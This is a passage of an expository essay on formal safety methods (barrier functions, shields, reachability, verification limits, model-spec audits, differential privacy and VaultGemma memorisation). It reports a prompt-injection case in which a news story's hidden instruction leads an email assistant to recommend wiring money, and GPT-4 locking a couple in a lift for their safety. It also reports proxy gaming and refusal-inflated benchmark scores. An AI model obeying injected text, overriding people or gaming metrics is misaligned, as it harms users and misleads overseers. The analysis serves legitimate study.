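The obstacle is computing V, which is usually stored on a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor aboard the robot, but each additional variable on such a grid still multiplies the work by 100. Neural networks can approximate V for much larger systems, but without the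 guarantee. One way to recover it is to use the network only to generate a candidate fallback, then check that fallback at run time by calculating all the states it could lead to.

### Control barrier functions

A filter that waits until the last moment tends to intervene abruptly. It may also switch rapidly back and forth if the main controller keeps pushing towards the boundary. Control barrier functions avoid this by slowing the approach. The engineer picks a function h that is non-negative on the chosen safe set and zero on its boundary. In every state, some available control must satisfy

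dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) presents the main theorem: any sufficiently smooth controller that always meets this condition keeps the system in the set, as long as the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary. If noise pushes the system slightly outside, h becomes negative and the condition requires it to rise, which brings the system back.

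Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 metres from a wall. Let h be the distance minus 2 metres, and let α(h) be 0.5h, with 0.5 in units of "per second". When the robot drives straight at the wall at speed u, h falls at the rate u, so the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.5 × (distance − 2).

At 10 metres from the wall the speed limit is 4 metres per second, and at 4 metres it is 1. If the main controller requests 3 metres per second, the filter allows this at 10 metres but cuts it to 1 at 4 metres. Even a robot that always drives at the limit never reaches the 2-metre line. If it starts at 10 metres, it is about 4.9 metres from the wall after two seconds and 2.4 metres after six.

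The filter chooses the replacement speed by minimising ½(u − u_requested)² subject to the barrier condition, which gives the permitted control closest to the request. With one variable, the answer is the smaller of the requested speed and the limit. For a robot with many motors, the problem is still easy enough for a computer to solve at every step, as long as the rate of change of h is linear in the controls.

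The example assumes that the controller sets the speed directly, whereas a real vehicle's controller sets its acceleration. Engineers often begin with such simplifications, and *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) is a tutorial on building barriers for complex robots from barriers for simpler models. They still have to check that the machine can do what the simple model requires. A robot that follows the limit exactly must slow down at 0.5 per second times its speed, so at 4 metres per second it must brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared. If α were 2h instead, the limit at 10 metres would be 16 metres per second, and the robot would have to brake at 32 metres per second squared. That is more than three times the acceleration of gravity, so the formula would permit a speed at which the brakes could not keep the robot safe.

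Ames and colleagues describe two remedies. One applies a similar condition to higher derivatives of h, such as the rate at which the closing speed changes. The other takes a known evasive manoeuvre, like full braking, and defines h(x) as the smallest margin the manoeuvre would leave. Sometimes a simple formula is enough. For a car following another, they use h = D − τv, where D is the gap, v is the follower's speed and τ is a time gap. This has the same form as the United Nations rule on following distance.

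Hess and colleagues run both kinds of filter on their braking example, with a main controller that never brakes. The last-moment filter does nothing until the car is 3.6 metres from the obstacle, then brakes at the full 5 metres per second squared. The barrier filter, with α(h) = 2h, starts braking at 6.6 metres and builds up to about 4 metres per second squared. In a driver-assistance test that Princeton University describes, participants were more satisfied with a barrier filter than with one that overrode them only at the last moment.

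No general method exists for finding h. Existing methods work only for certain types of system, and hand-designed barriers often rule out many safe states.

### Shields

A shield uses a finite model, so it suits requirements about sequences of events as well as physical quantities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out and, when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learning program controls the valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

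The researchers write the requirements in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". They combine these requirements with a rough model of the tank to make a game with 602 states. An imaginary opponent chooses the flows within the stated limits, and the controller chooses the valve position. An algorithm first marks the failure states as lost. It then marks every state from which the opponent can force the game into a lost state, and repeats this until there are no more to mark. The unmarked states form the safe set.

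The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From 94 litres, three seconds at the maximum inflow with no outflow would fill it. The shield also opens the valve early enough to keep about 4 litres in reserve, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds. The algorithm derived these numbers, which are not in the specification, by looking ahead.

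A shield can give the learning program a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the program's choice if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the specification, and that they forbid an action only if, in the model, it could lead to a violation that no later action could prevent. The model can ignore anything irrelevant to safety, such as the heater, but it must include everything the real tank can do. If a burst pipe lets out 5 litres a second, the guarantee no longer applies. Researchers have also built shields for fairness, which track the results of many decisions.

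### Why advocates prefer filters to refusals

Most safety filters for language models block requests or replies that they classify as harmful. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) argues that blocking is not always safe. If an AI agent driving a car towards an obstacle at speed refuses to steer, the refusal may cause a crash. A hospital assistant that withholds a patient's drug allergy from her surgeon keeps her information private but endangers her life. In control theory, doing nothing is one possible fallback, and the engineer has to show that it works.

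Pandya and colleagues also define failure by outcomes instead of wording. For a shopping assistant, the failure set could contain every bank balance below the customer's monthly cost of living. The margin is how far the balance is above that cost, and a politely worded purchase order can still be unsafe. They trained such filters for agents in simulated driving and shopping.

One filter can also protect many models, because it needs each proposed action but not the weights that produced it. Pandya and colleagues used the same filter with several language models. A statistical certificate, by contrast, applies to one version of one model. This advantage holds when the filter controls every way the model can affect the world, but using the filter still requires evidence that it works. Pandya and colleagues train their monitor and fallback by reinforcement learning, so the theorem about ideal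 filters does not automatically apply to theirs.

Bajcsy and Fisac state a version of that theorem for people and AI systems. They treat the user as the opponent in the game, so the filter must work for every action the user might take. This would handle attackers who choose their prompts, but only if the designer can say what users might do. Physics limits an aircraft's thrust and turning angle, but nothing comparable limits what a person may do with an answer. If the designer allows for every conceivable reaction, almost any useful reply could lead to harm, and the filter would block nearly everything. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot" problem. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest excluding some user behaviour, such as knowingly causing harm, but the guarantee then does not cover users who do it.

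Their theorem also concerns the AI system's internal picture of the situation, because the system cannot observe a user's injuries or feelings directly. It guarantees that this picture never enters a state the system would classify as a failure. If a remark hurts someone and the system does not detect it, the guarantee still holds. Bajcsy and Fisac offer some encouraging evidence, which they call anecdotal: OpenAI's GPT-4, given the popcorn conversation, warned that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. When they wrote, researchers had built safety filters only for physical systems that a few measurable quantities could describe.

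### Five conditions for a transfer

Hess and colleagues conclude that a filter can eliminate uncontrollable hazards only if engineers fully know the possible states, controls and disturbances and can measure them accurately. In practice, a filter can only make such hazards rarer. Proving that a safe set is valid may also take as much work as validating the original controller. Anyone who proposes a filter for privacy, fairness or truthfulness must therefore answer five questions.

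1. Can the filter observe the state? Reachability and barrier functions usually need a number for every relevant variable. A shield can work with categories, such as "more than 99 litres". For privacy, part of the state lies outside the transcript.

2. Is there a model of the dynamics? It can be rough, but it must allow for everything that can really happen. A model of text generation predicts the next words, while the harm may depend on how a reader reacts to them.

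3. Can the filter measure the margin to failure? Reachability and barrier functions use a quantity that shrinks as failure approaches, whereas a shield needs only a correct label for each failure state. Where the margin is a classifier's score, the filter controls a proxy. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, who apply a barrier to an idealised language model, accordingly limit their guarantees to that model and its toxicity score.

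4. Does the filter have enough control authority? Brakes must be strong enough for the speeds that the filter permits. A chatbot can change its next sentence, but it cannot make a reader forget the last one.

5. Is there a safe fallback from every state that the filter allows? A car can usually stop. For a chatbot, the designer has to name the equivalent, whether that is a refusal, a warning or a transfer to a human, and show that it avoids the failure set from wherever the conversation has got to.

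## The case that formulas cannot capture social and linguistic requirements

Proofs and safety filters both need a written definition of the failure set. Sceptics doubt that anyone can write one for privacy, fairness or truthfulness. Their arguments vary considerably in strength. The weakest comes from the theory of computation, although it sounds the most conclusive.

### Proofs about a model of human affairs

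Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* starts from the fact that a proof concerns a system of symbols. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that the program would not fail because of bugs, but not that every transistor would work or that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of it.

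A proof about a chatbot would leave out even more. To prove that a reply will not misinform anyone, a modeller would have to represent its readers, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. The user might post the reply online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. Checking the content would not be enough, since an authentic photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case, supporting formally verified software but denying that it can replace other work on AI safety.

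*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, answers both critics. Ammann argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is *sound*, meaning that everything in it is true. If a pipe can withstand 60 degrees, knowing only that the temperature stays below 50 is enough to prove that heat will not burst it. Dickson had objected that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating a human body for years, when the best simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann replies that one can show a virus to be harmless by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

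This kind of caution is much more restrictive when the model includes people. A sound model of a hospital must assume that anyone who reads a record might repeat it, so the only provably private assistant is one that sends nothing, which is the "freezing robot" problem again. The hospital can avoid this problem by specifying only who receives a record, but then the proof does not show whether the diagnosis stays private.

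Ammann concedes much of this, saying that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well, but does not seem a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. Hatfield-Dodds complained in response that advocates cite closed domains when asked whether the method is feasible, then the dangers of AI in general when asked why it matters. That seems a fair criticism of the advocacy. Hatfield-Dodds also asked for a demonstration. The 2026 proofs about 123 libraries are an impressive one, but they concern software, where the sceptics already thought proofs useful.

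### Formulas that take a side

Even a perfect model of the world would not settle which outcomes to forbid. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks what a developer has told a model by telling it to be "just". Any answer depends on culture, and probably on language and period too. When Anthropic invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a model, one proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations. Another was that AI should not be trained on the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) lists these two as conflicting. Any formula for "fair" will contradict some people's view of fairness, and some mathematical definitions of fairness are also incompatible with one another.

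The best reply is that a system's decisions reflect one side of the dispute with or without a formula. A lender's model approves some applicants and refuses others, and its pattern of decisions favours one idea of fairness even if nobody chose it. Writing the idea down lets people see it and object. Ammann makes the related point that a society could choose explicit specifications by collective deliberation, which is hard to do with rules that a model learns implicitly in training. People can also formalise the requirements they agree on, such as that a hospital should keep patients' records off its public website.

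Defenders of vague wording say that it lets rules adapt to new circumstances and lets people with different aims agree on a text. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested the second claim. They define a policy's ambiguity as disagreement about what it permits. Take the policy "students cannot use AI for their homework" and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course. If a share x of readers' verdicts says that the policy permits this, the score for the case is

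4x(1 − x).

The score is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.64 when four fifths say yes, and 1 when opinion divides evenly. A policy's overall score is the average over many cases. Dong and colleagues applied the measure to two large public discussions, expecting vaguer statements to win broader support, but found no such relationship. Vagueness seemed to soften strong agreement without converting opponents. The result is preliminary, since language models stood in for human readers, but it weakens the case for vagueness as a route to compromise. It does not weaken the case for flexibility, because a formula can include exceptions for context, such as whether the recipient is treating the patient, only if someone thinks of each one in advance.

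### Training against a proxy

Even when people agree on a requirement and find a good proxy for it, the proxy may stop being good once a system learns to satisfy it. This is Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In ordinary hospital letters, removing the patient's name does much to hide who the patient is. But if developers train a model to write informative letters and penalise only names, the model may learn to describe the patient as "the goalkeeper of the town's football team", which incurs no penalty but identifies the patient to every local reader.

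Scores for following rules have the same weakness. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, built a test that measures how much of any given rulebook a model obeys. Their main score leaves out questions that the model declines to answer. A model that breaks 20 of 100 equally weighted rules scores 80 per cent. If it starts declining every question about ten of the rules it breaks, those ten drop out and its score rises to 80 out of 90, or 89 per cent, even though it obeys no more rules than before. Rhodes and Singer acknowledge this flaw and propose a separate measure of excessive refusal.

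Ammann's answer is to use the specification as a limit instead of a goal. Engineers state which conditions the system must avoid and judge its performance separately, so the system gains nothing by scoring better on the safety measure than the limit requires. Other AI programs can search for surprising cases that the specification allows, and people can then correct the specification. Both measures help, and most rival approaches to AI safety also have a gap between what people intend and what they specify. However, the system still has an incentive to exploit that gap if an output that meets the limit but defeats its purpose earns more reward than one that serves it. The resulting harm depends on the proxy. A car can do little to improve its radar reading except keep its distance, but a language model can identify a person in many ways without using a name.

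### What Rice's theorem rules out

Other sceptics argue that the whole enterprise is mathematically impossible. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, holds that complete control of advanced AI, meaning full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable, partly because of limits on what computers can compute.

The theorem people usually have in mind is Henry Gordon Rice's, from 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

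Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually halts. It follows that no perfect checker can exist for the property "never prints Ms Jones's diagnosis". If one did, we could use it to find out whether any program P halts. We would write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints the diagnosis. The new program prints the diagnosis exactly when P halts, so checking it would solve Turing's problem.

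Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It still allows a proof about a particular program, and engineers can write programs in a form that makes proofs easier. It also allows a checker that approves only good programs but sometimes rejects a good one or gives up. The gatekeepers that advocates propose work this way, blocking any action that arrives without a valid proof.

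Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply to an ordinary chatbot. A model with fixed weights that stops after 100 tokens always halts, so in principle one could feed it every permitted prompt and read every possible reply. The number of possible replies is too large for this in practice, but that doesn't rule out proof. Claude's proofs about software libraries covered even more inputs than that, because the structure of the code allowed one argument to cover vast numbers of them at once. Nobody has found comparable structure in the weights of a large language model. This is a serious practical difficulty, but no theorem shows that it is permanent.

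The theorem also does not concern meaning in the everyday sense. It cannot be applied to the question of whether a sentence reveals a secret until someone has defined which sentences do, and the sceptics' other arguments are about that definition.

### Principles in ordinary language

Chatbot developers mostly write principles in ordinary language, rather than formulas, and train models to follow them. OpenAI publishes the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution*. In Anthropic's original method, which He and colleagues describe, a model uses a randomly chosen principle to criticise and revise a draft reply, and developers train on the revisions. Next, a model judges which of two replies better follows a principle, and reinforcement learning rewards the kind of reply it picks. What the trained model learns therefore depends on how the judging model interprets the principle.

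Such readings can surprise people. He and colleagues told GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple who seemed unaware of a lockdown during a deadly epidemic asked for the lobby, and GPT-4 decided to shut the doors and keep the couple inside for their own safety.

Translating ordinary language into logic tends to lose the distinctions between "may", "should" and "must". In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) therefore checked the *Model Spec* for contradictions without translating it. They split the text into 405 rules, each with the conditions under which it applies and the behaviour it requires. The document ranks its sections by authority, which settles conflicts between levels, so they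 looked only for conflicts within a level. To avoid comparing more than 80,000 pairs of rules, they grouped related rules into 32 sets and asked a language model to find conflicts. For each conflict, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules apply and no reply can satisfy both.

The model reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one, a user submits code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only code back. One rule is to change only what the user asked to change, and another is that code meant for use should run. Five is few for such a long document, though the method may have missed others. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the report.

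Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in specifications indirectly, by measuring how much models disagree. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, gave them to twelve models, and found substantial disagreement on over 70,000. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 judge the replies of five OpenAI models, including o3 itself, against an earlier version of the *Model Spec*. Where the five disagreed most, the judges found that all of them violated the spec in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues infer that the spec itself is often at fault. Xie and colleagues object that models can also differ because of their training or abilities, and that this method would miss any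 contradiction that every model resolves in the same way.

### Different readers, different rules

A consistent document can still mean different things to different readers. Zhang and colleagues gave three judges the whole *Model Spec* and asked whether 5,000 replies complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of the replies. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One reply outlined a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. One judge passed it because it contained nothing false, while another failed it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate, and people could easily disagree about this too.

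He and colleagues tested 56 individual rules adapted from Anthropic's principles. Five openly available models judged whether replies from real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85 per cent. This measure is demanding because a single dissenter among the five models counts as disagreement.

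Some of the disagreement between models arises because individual models are inconsistent. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, asked models which of two replies better satisfied a given principle. Different models agreed 73 per cent of the time, but a single model agreed with itself only about 81 per cent of the time. Different readings of the principles thus account for perhaps a third of the disagreement between models. These were short principles that language models had inferred from records of people's choices, so models may apply published documents more consistently.

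Clifford and colleagues also found that a list of principles does not determine a decision, because someone must decide how to resolve conflicts between them. A model that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote among the principles 73 per cent of the time. Filtering and rewriting the principles raised agreement to 78 per cent. In another study, He and colleagues got their judges to agree more often by telling them how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or according to its purpose, as courts do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* recommends adding decided cases from many cultures to show what the principles mean.

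Any claim that a model obeys its rules depends partly on who judges it. Rhodes and Singer report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed 70.7 per cent of the strict rules they tested from OpenAI's own document, while two Claude models failed 0 and 9.1 per cent of Anthropic's. The judge was a Claude model. When the researchers substituted judges from two other companies, the ranking stayed the same, but one model's overall score moved by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking is therefore better supported than the percentages. By contrast, two people who apply the same formula to the same measurements get the same answer, even if they disagree about whether it was the right formula.

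### Specification as an engineering discipline

Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, accept that current specifications are poor but think this is largely because nobody has made a profession of writing them. Database designers and cryptographers share terms, design principles, ways to combine one another's work, and procedures for changing it. Kumar and Jha find none of these well established for AI specifications. For example, one team writes a "constitution" and another a "policy", and the two cannot be combined even when they express the same rule.

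They propose six tests of a good specification. Experts in the subject, such as doctors, should be able to write it. It should combine with other specifications, use words consistently and account for attackers. Every decision to block an action should be traceable to a particular version of its text, and someone should have the authority to change the text.

Their main example is an imagined assistant that drafts emails for a financial firm. An attacker publishes a news story containing a hidden instruction to recommend that the client wire money to a certain account. The assistant summarises the story and follows the instruction, and a busy manager sends the email. Kumar and Jha argue that a simple rule would have prevented this, but no one had written it in a form that a program could check. Under that rule, the assistant may use text from the news service to write a summary but not to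 recommend actions.

One half of that rule is easy to check, because software can record where a text came from. The other half requires judging whether a sentence recommends an action, which is unclear for a sentence like "clients who moved their funds early avoided losses". A stricter rule, that no account number from a news story may appear in an email, can be checked but would still allow other tricks. Better engineering would have caught this attack, and probably many like it, without settling what counts as a recommendation. Kumar and Jha's evidence that the whole scheme can work is so far a prototype, still under development, for agents that move data between databases.

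### Where the three views part

Hardly anyone in this debate objects to proofs about file names or filters for braking distances, and Ammann and Dickson agree that the strongest guarantees cannot cover chatbot safety. The participants disagree about how much of an ordinary requirement's meaning a precise version can keep. They question whether a mathematical bound on what a model reveals about one person's record expresses what people mean by privacy, whether any one formula can stand for fairness, and whether anyone can specify truthfulness when no instrument measures truth.

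Other disputes are about enforcement. It is unclear whether training can satisfy several requirements at once, and a filter that watches one run at a time may be unable to enforce a condition that applies across many runs. Advocates of filters for language models must also show that controlling a classifier's score controls what the text means. Even if it does not, it may still be possible to constrain an agent's actions, since a program can check the address on an email more easily than the implications of its contents.

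## Does differential privacy say what people mean by privacy?

Of the three properties, privacy is the best suited to formal specification. Researchers have had a precise definition, *differential privacy*, since 2006. Engineers can design a training procedure to meet it and prove that the procedure does. Google has trained a whole language model this way. Differential privacy requires that adding one person's record to a dataset hardly change what comes out of it, which is one thing people want from privacy. It doesn't address a hospital assistant that emails a patient's diagnosis to her employer. Contextual integrity, another account of privacy, covers that case. Researchers have written much of it down in logic, but a person still has to judge whether some of its conditions are met.

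### With and without one record

Differential privacy compares the results of an analysis with and without a person's record. Requiring instead that nobody learn anything about a person from the data would rule out every useful dataset. For example, a study showing that smoking causes cancer reveals something about every known smoker, including those who took no part in it.

An old survey method illustrates the idea. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its staff have opened a patient's record out of curiosity. Each employee secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the employee tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A guilty employee says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an innocent one with probability 1/4, so a "yes" does not prove that the employee is guilty. The hospital can still estimate the total. If a share p of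 the staff are guilty, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 30 per cent "yes" suggests that about 10 per cent are guilty.

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, give the general definition. Two datasets are *neighbouring* if one contains a record that the other lacks and they are otherwise identical. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets d and d′ and every set S of possible results,

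Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

In the survey, neighbours differ in one employee's true answer, which changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 3. So ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. When M trains a language model, the result is that model, and S could be the set of models that correctly complete "Ms Jones suffers from". With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. If training without Ms Jones's record would produce such a model with probability 1 in 10,000, training with it does so with probability at most 7.4 in 10,000, plus δ.

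The term δ allows for rare results that exceed the factor. It has to be very small, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, it would publish one person's record on average.

Differential privacy is a hyperproperty, since it compares training runs on different datasets. An auditor cannot establish it by examining a finished model, because careless training could in principle produce the same weights. The proof must cover the training procedure, and someone must also check that the developer followed it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) addresses how to verify such training on older graphics processors.

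The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, even one who has the model's weights and controls every other record, and further analysis of the result can't weaken it. Privacy losses also add up in a known way. Two procedures run on the same data, each with an ε of 1, have a combined ε of at most 2 (*composition*). The factor for k records together is e^(kε) (*group privacy*), so a couple's two records have a factor of about 55 when ε = 2.

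### Clipping and noise

The gradient for one training example is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction of change that would most increase the model's error on that example. Training moves the weights the other way. To make training private, one could simply add noise to the finished weights. But nobody has a good bound on how far a single record can move them, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues therefore limit each record's influence at every step:

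1. Pick a random batch, including each of the N examples with probability L/N, so that a batch contains L examples on average.
2. Compute each example's gradient g separately. If its length ‖g‖ exceeds a limit C, scale it down to length C by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C).
3. Add up these clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divide by L.
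4. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction to this noisy average.

Clipping with C = 1 shrinks a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.3, 0.4) unchanged. Without clipping, one very unusual record could change the weights a lot. Clipping ensures that adding or removing a record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. If σ is 4, that maximum change is a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, and someone watching a single step could hardly detect it.

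But a record may appear in many batches, and the information leaked about it accumulates. A *privacy accountant* tracks this leakage. The privacy loss for a result o is ln(Pr[M(d) = o] / Pr[M(d′) = o]), which varies with the random noise. Adding up the worst loss from every step overstates the total, because the worst loss is very unlikely to occur at every step. Abadi and colleagues instead bound the average of e^(λ × loss) for various values of λ. The logarithms of these averages add from step to step, and the accountant converts their total into an ε for a chosen δ.

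In one example, each batch holds 1 per cent of the data, σ is 4, δ is 10^-5 and training takes 10,000 steps. For this training, the best earlier theorem gives an ε of 9.34, a factor of about 11,000, while the new accounting gives 1.26, a factor of about 3.5. A large published ε may therefore result from a loose proof as well as from a model that leaks information.

*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists the method's drawbacks. Computing a separate gradient for every example takes more time and memory, the results depend heavily on settings such as C and σ, and the noise often makes models much less accurate.

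### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google pre-trained entirely with differential privacy. The training data were the 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles that Google had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. Each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the privacy guarantee for each sequence has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10^-10.

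That δ is large for a dataset of this size. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly more than one divided by the number of sequences. At that level, the definition alone would allow a whole sequence to leak. Gaussian noise doesn't leak whole sequences this way, though, and the same training run also satisfies the definition with a smaller δ and a somewhat larger ε.

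Google trained VaultGemma on batches of about 518,000 sequences to limit the effect of the noise on each step. Independent noise in a billion numbers has a total length of about σC × √(10^9), which is roughly 19,400C at VaultGemma's σ of 0.614. Averaged over a batch of 1,000, the noise would be 19 times as long as the average gradient can be, so each step would be almost pure noise. A batch of 518,000 reduces it to about 4 per cent of the gradient's maximum length. In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) therefore recommend a much smaller model and much larger batches than developers would choose without differential privacy.

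VaultGemma is weak for its size. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 51.8 per cent, against 71.3 for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, it scored 39.1 against 61.0, and the gap was wider still on trivia questions. Sinha and McKenna judge it to be as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates somewhat how much privacy reduces performance, because VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2 design.

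To test for memorisation, Google drew about a million samples uniformly from its training sources. It gave each model the first 50 tokens of a sample and compared the next 50 tokens the model generated with the original. All the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some of the samples. VaultGemma reproduced none, even when the testers allowed up to 10 per cent of the text to differ. If the samples were representative, we can be 95 per cent confident that VaultGemma's memorisation rate is below 3 in a million. Across 12.7 billion sequences, that could still mean up to about 38,000 memorised ones.

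### Passages with many copies

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested for memorisation where it was most likely. They took 14,460 passages of 100 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage occurs there at least five times, and its first 50 tokens are always followed by the same next 50. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma reproduced the rest exactly for 7.6 per cent of the passages. Gemma2-2B, a non-private model built to a similar recipe, did so for 10.9 per cent.

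The difference suggests that private training helped, but it is hard to tell how much. Gemma2-2B is about twice VaultGemma's size, and larger models memorise more. Llama-3.2-1B, which is closer in size but had different training data, completed 10.7 per cent. No one outside Google can confirm that VaultGemma's training data included these passages. A model might complete standard legal wording, for example, after seeing only similar texts.

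Even if every passage was in the data, the result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound is per record and Google counts each copy of a passage as a separate record. For five copies, the group-privacy rule multiplies ε by five, so the factor by which training on the passage can raise the chance of an output grows from about 7 to about 22,000. If a model not trained on a passage would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing it, the guarantee keeps that chance below 8 in 100,000 when the training data contains one copy, but allows it to reach 22 per cent when there are five.

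But five copies cannot explain every success. In one case VaultGemma correctly completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 characters that serves as a file's fingerprint. The chance of guessing 20 such characters is about 1 in 10^24, which is still negligible when multiplied by 22,000. That leaves only the δ term, which grows to about 4 in 10 million for five copies. So if Google carried out the training correctly, the hash must have been in more than five sequences. This is quite likely, because five is the minimum count in a much smaller collection, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. By thirteen copies the δ term exceeds 1, so the published figures no longer rule anything out.

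Diwan and colleagues also gave the model 200 prompts that asked for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the answers matched real people. This is weak evidence of memorisation, as they acknowledge, because a model can also match a real person by combining a common name with a plausible employer.

Removing duplicates before training would strengthen the protection for passages like these, but not for a fact that many people have each described in their own words. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences support.

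### Choosing the unit

A sequence of 1,024 tokens is a convenient unit for engineers, but it doesn't correspond to anything people want to protect. Google's software splits long documents into several sequences and combines short documents into one. A patient's 10,000-token account of her illness fills about ten sequences, so ε rises from 2 for a single sequence to 20 for the whole account, and the factor e^ε rises to nearly 500 million.

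Sinha and McKenna say that user-level privacy, which treats everything from one user as a single record, is better wherever data clearly belong to particular users. A hospital could treat each patient's file as one record, but it would need more noise, or far more patients, because the noise would have to hide a whole file instead of a page.

For text from the web, even the user is the wrong unit to protect, because the author is often not the person the text is about. If thirty friends post about a woman's divorce, user-level privacy limits what each friend's posts contribute, but the model may still learn about the divorce from all thirty. To protect her, the developer would have to find every passage about her and treat them as one record, and do the same for everyone else. An inherited disease that appears in ten relatives' medical files causes the same difficulty, because the information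 concerns the whole family.

Developers also choose which stage of training to protect. Many apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security, because it may have memorised personal details in pre-training.

### Inferences and conversations

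Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn general patterns and apply them to individuals. Suppose a supermarket learns from its sales data that customers who suddenly stop buying bread often have diabetes. It then sends one such customer an advertisement for blood-sugar monitors, and his family sees it. His own purchases may have contributed almost nothing to the pattern, so the training was private by the definition, but he would probably still say that the supermarket had invaded his privacy. The definition's defenders can reply that a rule against learning such patterns would also forbid the study of smoking and cancer. That is a good reason to keep the definition, but some other rule must then govern what the supermarket does with its inference.

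The guarantee also doesn't cover information that a model receives after training. Google's model card for VaultGemma limits the guarantee to the training data. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant receives a patient's diagnosis when a doctor opens the patient's record. Even if the model was trained on no personal data, so that ε was zero, it could forward that record to the patient's employer.

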